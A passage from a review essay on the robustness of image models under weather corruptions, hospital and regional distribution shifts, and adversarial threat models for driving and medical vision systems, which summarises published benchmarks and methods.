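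Simulators can produce severe weather on demand. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) tested a model that assigns every pixel to a category such as road or vehicle. The metric was intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The score fell from 0.663 in clear simulated weather to 0.365 in fog and 0.385 in rain.

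Researchers added image perturbations to the camera feed of a lane-keeping network that they had trained separately in two simulators. Artificial snow caused 35 of 50 drives to fail in one simulator and 2 of 50 in the other. Changes in contrast caused 5 failures in the first and 24 in the second. Developers can draw up a common list of corruptions, but they can't assume that the worst ones for another system will be the worst for theirs.

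Tests on real images are becoming more demanding, though the datasets are still small. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K and tests them on ACDC, which contains driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. *FogDrive* (2026) counts 4,006 images in ACDC, about 1,000 of them foggy, and 101 in the older Foggy Driving set. By comparison, the largest benchmark from the CARLA driving simulator has more than 2.5 million frames. BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from Swiss ones, so a lower score on ACDC reflects a change of country as well as of weather. ACDC's matching clear-weather images can help separate the two effects.

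Average precision also doesn't show car makers how a detector performs at the single confidence threshold a car uses, because it combines results over many thresholds. If fog lowers every confidence score, a fixed threshold may discard objects that the detector has found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each weather condition can recover these objects, and how many false detections this adds.

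Other sensors help because weather affects them differently. According to *ObsDriveBench* (2026), bad weather lowers contrast and adds noise in camera images and makes LiDAR readings sparse and unstable, while radar holds up better but gives only coarse shapes. The benefit of combining these sensors in a car is hard to measure. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) presents a simulated benchmark that applies physically based degradation to the camera and LiDAR data but leaves the radar data unchanged, for lack of a validated model of how weather degrades it. The paper cites field studies in which radar stayed reliable in fog and rain, but its benchmark can't test that reliability because it assumes it.

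### Mixing augmentations

The most common remedy is to train on altered images, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach. Simple versions often disappoint because a network may memorise the particular alterations it sees in training. AugMix, by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, makes the alterations too varied for that. For each training image, the method works as follows:

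1. Make three copies and put each through a random chain of one to three operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing the number of colours.
2. Average the three copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original in a random proportion, which keeps the picture recognisable.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixed image.
5. Train the model to classify the original correctly and to give similar answers on all three versions.

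If $p$ is the model's set of output probabilities on the original and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those on the mixed images, the loss is

$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\big],\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{3}(p+p_1+p_2)$$

The second term resembles the one in TRADES, but it compares random alterations instead of searching for the worst one, so training needs no attack steps.

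With ResNet-50, AugMix lowered mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, compared with a standard model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained themselves. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Some of that second gain may come from longer training, since the AugMix model made 180 passes through the data, twice the usual number. Hendrycks and colleagues also added AugMix's components one at a time and measured the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Random chains of operations gave the largest reduction, from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing the chains lowered the error to 13.1%, and the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

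### Training on noise

Rusak and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method. They fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with strong Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch, leaving the other half clean to protect clean accuracy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and they found that the results depended heavily on this value.

They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, trained to find whatever kind confuses the classifier most:

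$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

The maximum here is outside the average over images, unlike in ordinary adversarial training, so the noise network uses one distribution $p_\phi$ for all images. This makes it a much weaker adversary, which may be why the classifier loses so little accuracy on clean images.

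All the models in this comparison are versions of ResNet-50, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | The 12 that are not noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Learned noise and stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

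The last column is the fairest test of noise training, because the middle column includes corruptions very similar to those used in training. Training with Gaussian noise still raised accuracy in the last column by almost 5 points, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Adding stylised images, which are training pictures repainted with the textures of artworks, gave the best results on corruptions but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. Even the best method recovered only 13 of the 37 points that standard training lost to corruption.

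Averages can also hide worse performance on particular corruptions. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites earlier experiments in which training on Gaussian noise made models worse at handling fog and low contrast, which would be a bad tradeoff for a car's vision system.

### Updating the model's statistics in use

Some of the damage can be repaired without any retraining. Many vision networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature by its mean and variance over the training images. Fog changes those means and variances, so the rescaling no longer fits. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, re-estimated them from the degraded images, which don't need labels. With $n$ recent images, the new mean is

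$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{recent}}$$

where $N$ sets how much weight the training data keeps. If a feature averaged 2 in training and averages 1 in fog, then with $N=16$ the estimate is 1.67 after 8 foggy images and 1.25 after 48. The variance follows the same rule.

This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 65.0% with 8 images and to 62.2% with all of them. It also adds to the gains from better training, raising an AugMix model's accuracy on corrupted images from 48.3% to 59.8%. It doesn't help on clean images, and small batches can lower accuracy because they give poor estimates.

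The method needs conditions that persist. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method would therefore suit a car in a long snowstorm or a scanner with a constant defect better than a car passing in and out of tunnels. The test batches also contained unrelated photographs, while successive frames from a car show nearly the same street, so a car might need images from a longer stretch of road to get equally good estimates.

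### Adding real data

Using real bad-weather images removes the question of whether a simulation is realistic, but somebody has to collect and label them. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to label images recorded by a test car with five cameras, covering 25 combinations of route, weather and light. Standard detectors then train on the labelled images.

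Training on a broader range of images may help as much as training on images of bad weather. Schneider and colleagues compared two copies of a ResNeXt-101 network, one trained only on ImageNet and the other first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs. The ImageNet-only copy had an mCE of 66.6%, and the other had 51.7%. Updating the normalisation statistics lowered the ImageNet-only copy's mCE by 9.9 points and the other's by only 0.1, so the broader data had apparently removed the problem that the update corrects.

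### When the training images resemble the test

Researchers usually keep the 15 test corruptions out of training, and Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra types for tuning. These precautions may not be enough, because training images can still resemble the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained models on images made by overlaying shifted copies of the same picture. The models got better at handling motion blur, which was not in their training data, but the overlaid copies look a lot like motion blur.

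To test the idea more widely, they trained a model with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple augmentations. They measured how each augmentation and each corruption changed the internal features of a standard network, then took the distance from each corruption to the most similar augmentation. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the model's error. A few similar examples were enough to keep the error low. When training mixed impulse noise with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero.

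They then built a new test from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard and concentric waves, and made it about as hard as ImageNet-C for a standard model. On ImageNet-C, AugMix had beaten standard training by 8.9 points, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of the image, had beaten it by 8.8. On the new test, AugMix's advantage shrank to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1.

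This is a serious objection to ranking methods by a single benchmark, but a weaker one to working on corruptions. AugMix kept more than half of its advantage on the new test, and five models that relied mainly on more data or different architectures showed no consistent loss. Mintun and colleagues recommend using broad sets of augmentations and dividing corruption types into training, validation and test groups, as researchers already do with images. It also matters which corruptions a system will meet. A car needs robustness to glare, which Mintun and colleagues suggest as the kind of condition a benchmark might miss, but it doesn't need robustness to checkerboards.

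The driving studies offer some evidence that training on perturbed images also helps in unfamiliar conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their pixel-labelling model on perturbed images, and its score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in simulated fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in simulated rain. The perturbations included a fog filter but no rain, so the gain was larger in the less familiar condition. But the retraining also used an additional driving scene, and the score in clear weather rose from 0.663 to 0.718, so the new scenery may explain part of the improvement.

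Gains have been smaller on real images. Michaelis and colleagues added stylised copies of the training images, which raised average precision in the densest simulated fog from 18.7 to 26.2. In real snow it rose only from 23.6 to 24.2, and at night from 21.5 to 22.5. Clean scores on these driving datasets fell by at most 0.1, so the method was still worth using. Researchers disagree about whether synthetic tests predict performance under natural shifts more generally.

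Testing in real weather answers the objection most directly, but showing that failures are rare takes a lot of images. If a system makes no serious error on 101 independent foggy images, the number in the Foggy Driving dataset, its developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate in such fog is below about 3%. If it made no serious error on a thousand such images, the limit would fall to 0.3%, which still allows a failure about every eleven seconds at 30 frames a second.

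## The case for preparing for new places, hospitals and equipment

A self-driving car taken to another country encounters road signs, vehicles and junctions that were not in its training images. A tumour detector sold to another hospital has to work with different patients, scanners and ways of staining tissue. Software can add fog to a photograph, but it has no comparable filter for simulating another hospital's patients. People who prioritise distribution shift think that changes like these matter most, and they would spend the money on varied training data, tests at new sites and monitoring after release.

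The case for preparing for new places, hospitals and equipment depends partly on whether robustness to edited images also helps with images from those settings. If it does, a developer who has already trained a system on images with added noise and fog may have little left to do.

### Testing 204 classifiers on new photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. The synthetic conditions were corruptions, attacks and changes of artistic style, while the natural ones used unedited pictures. One natural condition was ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original test set, so an ideal classifier should too.

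More accurate models usually do better on new photographs as well, which makes it hard to say what counts as robust. In an example from the paper, one model falls from 80% on the familiar test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is ahead on both tests but loses 14 points, while the first loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

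$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the familiar test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ gives the new-test accuracy to expect from a standard model with that familiar accuracy. They estimated $\beta$ by fitting a line to 78 standard models. Suppose $\beta$ is 70% for a model with 80% familiar accuracy and 80% for one with 90%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second −4.

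Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ that has had an intervention with the same model $f$ before it:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If an intervention had turned the 90% model into the 80% model, the 80% model's relative robustness would be 75 − 76, or −1 point. The intervention would have raised effective robustness by 9 points while making the model worse on both tests. A useful intervention needs positive scores on both measures, and few of the models achieved that.

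Robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and robustness to attacks was not correlated with it (−0.05). Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions had a relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the standard models got more of the difficult frames right.

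The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, though the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. In the best case, extra data reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because cutting ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

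These results are evidence against using a corruption score as a stand-in for performance in new places. Synthetic training can still help, though. On ImageNet-R, a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects, a model trained with AugMix and a related augmentation had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Taori and colleagues also say their findings are no reason to stop research on attacks, which are a security problem in any case.

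### What larger pretrained models have changed

Two years later, results on ordinary photographs were much better. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) looked for classifiers that kept at least 90% of their ImageNet accuracy under natural shifts. They found three: the largest version of OpenAI's CLIP (94%), ALIGN (98%) and BASIC (97%). All three had learned to match images with text, from at least 400 million examples. One of the best models from the earlier study kept 81%. The three models handled new kinds of photograph better than degraded ones. No model tested kept 90% under artificial changes such as blur and noise, and CLIP kept 68%.

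It is less clear how much this helps with unusual images such as tissue slides. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP could learn many new tasks almost perfectly and still be very sensitive to small shifts within them. When a shift was rare in the pretraining data, CLIP lost disproportionately more accuracy than models trained from scratch.

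A pretrained model is probably the best place to start, but a hospital can't assume that success on photographs will extend to its scans. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised one method's accuracy from 49% to 66% on real-world datasets, but large general-purpose models were often less effective on those datasets than on controlled ones. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard benchmarks are too easy for CLIP because its pretraining data overlap with them. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) reports that large pretrained models still perform worse under distribution shift.

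### Models that recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a model trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The test measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training sites and 0.815 on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

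Part of the first score came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites. It used the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because in roughly three quarters of the pairs that AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH.

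The shortcut is useless within a single hospital, and when tested on each hospital separately, the same model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its score of 0.815 at Indiana is no worse than either. The fall from 0.931 therefore mostly shows that the pooled test overstated the model's ability, and is weak evidence about whether Indiana's X-rays were harder to read. The pooled test would still have badly misled a buyer. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 23% of them in Indiana.

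Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at the training sites and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the Indiana scores are imprecise, but the gap in the second experiment is too large to be due to chance.

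Training at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers. A network could tell the two departments apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Models trained on images from a single region also did poorly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such images to contain fewer shortcuts.

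### Tissue slides and other medical tests

The best-known benchmark for a change of hospital is Camelyon17, one of ten datasets from real applications in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. A standard model trained on slides from three hospitals was right on 93.2% of patches from those hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a new one, where guessing would give 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the training and got 96.6% at the familiar hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at two new ones. It used the same 2016 network design, so it confirms the original drop but doesn't show how a newer model would do.

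Koh and colleagues warn that a gap like this can come from the change of hospital or from harder images at the new one. The cleanest comparison would be to train a second model on data from the new hospital and test both models there, but that takes more labelled images than most hospitals have. Some models in a later study reached about 95% at Camelyon17's new hospital, which suggests its images aren't too hard.

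Most drops in radiology seem to be smaller. The 2025 systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* examined six models that researchers had tested on both their own data and outside data. All six did worse on the outside data, though overall accuracy and AUC were only slightly lower. The largest falls were often in specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears. One fracture detector, trained on younger patients, had much lower specificity in older ones. Lower specificity sends more healthy people for further tests and takes up radiologists' time.

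### From New York to California

The evidence from driving is weaker. Koh and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K images from New York to identify which of nine types of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in each image. Its accuracy was 87.9% on other New York images and 86.9% on images from California. In a second experiment, the model did slightly better on images taken outside daylight hours (89.7%) than on a mixture of day and night images (87.1%).

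The task is only to notice whether a picture contains a car, which is much easier than drawing a box around the car, especially at night when only its tail lights may be visible. Koh and colleagues suggest that detection would be a better test, and the daytime detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested lost more than a quarter of its score at night. New York and California also have similar traffic signs, so a move from New York to a country with different signs and vehicles might do more damage.

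Koh and colleagues left the driving data out of WILDS because they wanted datasets with large performance drops. WILDS therefore shows that large drops happen in real applications, but not how common they are. Citing its average gap as the typical drop when a system moves to a new place overstates the case.

### Whether better clean accuracy carries over

There is a lot of evidence that models that do better on familiar images also do better elsewhere. If this were true everywhere, developers could concentrate on clean accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data for thousands of models. On many pairs of datasets, the models' rescaled accuracies lay almost exactly on a line. The line explained 98% of the variation for satellite images from later years and over 99% for a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set. Changing the network's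 size, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% at the new one. Strong augmentation narrowed this range, but pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy in familiar settings and accuracy in new ones can even be inversely related. They took ten networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern became clearer when they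 trained groups of classifiers with a penalty that made each rely on different features. They also found inverse relations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, although one of these contains text and another has artificially altered backgrounds.

Some features predict the label in the training data but cause errors elsewhere. Suppose one model uses tissue structure and is right 88% of the time at any hospital. Another also uses the stain's tint, and is right 95% of the time at the training hospitals but 60% at a new one. A developer who chooses by clean accuracy will install the second. More data from the same hospitals won't help, because the tint will predict the label just as well in the added images.

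Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because of how they chose their models. Plotting all ten networks on one chart, with only models trained for the same number of passes, hides the downward slopes in a vertical band. Studies that keep only the models with the best clean accuracy can't find the pattern at all.

Wrong labels can also reverse the usual relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), satellite-image models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse on shifted data when the training labels contained errors and the models had learned to reproduce those errors. The usual positive relation returned when the labels were correct or training stopped early. This could matter in medicine, where researchers often use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, as Zech and colleagues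 did for two of their three hospital systems.

Clean accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide when the new images were collected in much the same way as the old ones, but it is unreliable for a new hospital. So an intervention's effect on accuracy also depends on where one measures it. An intervention that lowers accuracy by a point at the hospital where the model was developed might raise it by several at the next one.

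### Training for places not yet seen

Broader data is the most direct remedy, but the choice of data matters. Zech and colleagues' pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.756 for a model trained only on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.725 for one trained only on NIH's. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but there is no sign that pooling did harm. Their experiment with equal pneumonia rates suggests that pooling could help more if developers collected or sampled the data so that the hospital did not predict the disease.

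Domain generalisation methods try to do something similar during training. They use labels that record which hospital, camera or region each image came from, called its domain. Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss on whichever training domain is doing worst. If $P_d$ is the distribution of images in domain $d$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\max_d\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

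CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the model's internal features. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier would differ from one domain to another. Koh and colleagues compared all three with ordinary training. The slide and satellite scores are percentages correct, and the wildlife score is an average over species that weights rare and common ones equally.

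| Training | Tissue slides, new hospital | Wildlife photographs, new cameras | Satellite images, later years, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| CORAL | 59.5 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| IRM | 64.2 | 15.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | 23.9 | 30.8 |

Ordinary training scored highest or close to it every time. The tissue scores varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the small difference there between ordinary training and Group DRO means little. Group DRO did help on a dataset of online comments, where the training data already included every group. It raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. The method may therefore be better suited to a clinic that knows which of its patients are underrepresented than to one preparing for hospitals it has never seen.

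Results on other benchmarks have been similarly disappointing. DomainBed tested 14 methods on seven image datasets under the same rules, and according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) it showed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Newer methods do somewhat better. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports averages of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best newer method on PACS, which tests models on a style of picture absent from their training, such as sketches or cartoons. But on sketches, that newer method and ordinary training both score about 77%.

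A method can also do well at one strength of shift and poorly at the next. Li and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 domain generalisation methods, then tested them on ten levels of noise. They picked the models that did best at level four. On a small network, accuracy with ordinary training fell from 78% at that level to 48% at level five, while accuracy with a method called Mixup fell from 93% to 84%. On a larger network, Mixup had the bigger drop, from 85% to 49%, while ordinary training fell from 97% to 84%. Handwritten digits are very different from X-rays, but the result is a reason not to choose a method based on one outside test.

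### Correcting and checking a model on site

A hospital can often improve a model's outputs without retraining it. If pneumonia is much rarer than in the training data, the model's probabilities will be too high. Let $p$ be the model's probability, $\pi$ the share of training patients with the disease and $\pi'$ the share at the new hospital. The corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

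For a model trained at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% and used at NIH's rate of 1.2%, the formula changes an output of 50% to about 2.3%. The formula assumes that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals and that both define it the same way. The second assumption was doubtful, since Mount Sinai's labels included cases that the radiologist had mentioned only as possible pneumonia.

This correction keeps patients in the same order, so it leaves the AUC unchanged and can't help a model that ranks them badly. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* fits a more flexible correction on the new hospitals' own data, with terms for individual slides that absorb differences in staining.

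Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar images and send them to a person or a backup system. The software scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and flags those above a threshold. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) cautions that it is often unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. Suppose 1% of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. It will refer 585 scans, of which 495 are familiar. At a new hospital it might flag almost everything, because networks can easily recognise where an X-ray came from. The staff would then know to test the model before using it, but they would not know which of its answers are wrong.

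Testing on site is therefore hard to avoid, and different tests catch different problems. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a review from 2026, sets out what each one covers:

- A random split of patients tests the model only on the mixture of hospitals it already knows.
- Holding out a whole site tests it on new scanners and populations.
- Testing on later patients shows the effect of changes in clinical practice.
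- Testing in another region shows whether it transfers to new institutions.
- A trial in live use also captures workflow, disease rates and how staff respond.

A held-out hospital can also help developers choose between models. On the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on held-out domains worked at least as well as choosing by accuracy on familiar ones, but the opposite was true on DomainBed's datasets. WILDS has many more domains, which may explain the difference.

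Passing these tests once isn't enough, because scanners, patients and procedures change. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that a model may get worse after installation without anyone noticing, and recommends reporting results for each site as well as the average. But a hospital that checks only 200 cases at a time will probably miss a small decline. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will usually score between 92% and 98% on 200 cases, so a fall to 90% would probably show up in the next 200, but a fall to 93% probably would not.

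## The case for choosing the threat model from the system's hazards

Safety engineers usually start with a harm, such as a car driving through a stop sign, and work back to whatever could cause it. On this view, a developer should first find the most likely cause of the harm or the easiest way to bring it about, which sometimes doesn't involve the vision model at all. Only then should the developer decide which image changes the model must withstand, such as those caused by attacks, fog or unfamiliar scanners.

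Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make this argument against much of the research on attacks in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences all assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm budget. Few of these papers described a real system whose attackers would face those limits.

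### What an attacker is free to do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that a person can't detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker may change the image visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop it, because viewers only want to follow the fight.
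- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit any image that looks genuine. A person banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards would take for a real face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain content, such as a spammer's advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

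They could not find a convincing real case of the first kind, the one closest to the usual research rules. The billing fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described a year later comes fairly close, because the clinic would not want a doctor to notice its changes. But the clinic could also send in a photograph of somebody else's malignant mole, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

A defence built for one kind of attacker can fail completely against another. Gilmer and colleagues tested the adversarially trained handwritten-digit model from Madry's group, which nobody had yet broken within its perturbation budget. When the attacker could alter the background while leaving the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A simpler attack, which drew a random line across the image and used no information about the model's internals, typically needed only six attempts to cause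 an error.

### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on defences often use the example of a stop sign with small changes that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an attacker would bother to make such changes. Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over, as wind sometimes does. These methods work against every model, in any light and from any angle.

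A car therefore has to cope with missing stop signs, signs that its detector misses, and pedestrians with road signs printed on their shirts, whether or not anyone attacks it. If it handles all this safely, a patch on a sign adds little danger. Otherwise, protecting the detector against patches still leaves attackers easier methods, such as removing the sign.

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's research centre tested how hard the more sophisticated route would be. They rebuilt a published patch attack on a traffic-sign classifier. The attack succeeded on 75% of simulated views, close to the published 78%, but on only 55% when they used a different set of distortions. In another test, a change of perspective lowered the success rate from 70% to 23%. When they stuck a printed patch on a real stop sign in a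 laboratory, a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked.

Hamon and Junklewitz concluded that an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge, and that altering the sign at random might work just as well. But they studied only one attack, and the stickers made by Eykholt's group had worked when viewed from a moving vehicle. Specialists seem able to use patches, but knocking over a sign takes much less work.

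### Waiting for an ordinary error

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing. They submit ordinary images and wait for the model to get one wrong. If the model's error rate is $e$ and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

Saxena and colleagues' standard sign reader misread 0.8% of ordinary signs, and their protected version misread 6.3%. With 20 ordinary signs, this attacker would succeed against the standard model 15% of the time and the protected one 73% of the time. A defence that raises ordinary error therefore makes the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed defences, many of which raised ordinary error, and recommend assuming that any such defence makes a system less secure unless its inventors can show otherwise.

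In a clinic, someone could carry out the attack by photographing a mole many times and submitting a picture that the model calls malignant. The formula would overstate their chance of success, because pictures of the same mole are not independent. On the road, an attacker can't choose which signs a stranger's car will meet, but they could buy the same model of car and drive it until it misses a sign. They would then know a junction where other cars may miss the sign too.

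Reducing error on ordinary inputs is not a complete defence either. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that a capable attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million such inputs.

### Replies from inside and outside the paper

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with this part of the argument and wrote a separate subsection. He argues that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Images made with the fast gradient sign method are an extremely small share of all possible images, but they give an attacker a direct way to cause errors in most undefended models. An attacker who relies on ordinary errors has to wait for one to occur.

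Goodfellow would settle the trade-off by estimating the conditions of use. He thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never present or always present. In his example, a model trained with adversarial logit pairing is a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model is not the best choice at any frequency. These figures come from a ten-step attack, and since stronger attacks usually find more errors, the real threshold is probably higher. Even 7.1% seems far too high an estimate of how often attackers would be present for stop signs.

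Scale is a better reason to worry about sophisticated attacks. Knocking over a sign affects one junction until somebody repairs the sign, and human drivers will notice it is missing. A patch that looks like graffiti might stay up for months, and the same design might work at thousands of junctions. Hamon and Junklewitz accept that their assessment would change substantially if someone could attack a whole fleet at once, perhaps through the servers that distribute its software. But an intruder with that much access might have simpler ways to cause crashes than altering images.

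A list of hazards is also limited to those someone thought of. Worst-case testing can reveal failures that nobody had imagined, as the first adversarial examples did. Starting from hazards therefore helps a developer more with ranking known routes to harm than with finding unknown ones.

### A missed stop sign under ISO 21448

Carmakers already have standard procedures for this kind of analysis. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, such as a broken camera that causes a car to miss a stop sign. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where every part works as intended but the design isn't good enough. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse.

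Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the process in an earlier version of the standard. For a stop sign, it might go like this:

1. Define the hazard as entering a junction without stopping, and judge how severe a collision would be, how often cars meet such junctions and whether anyone could prevent the crash.
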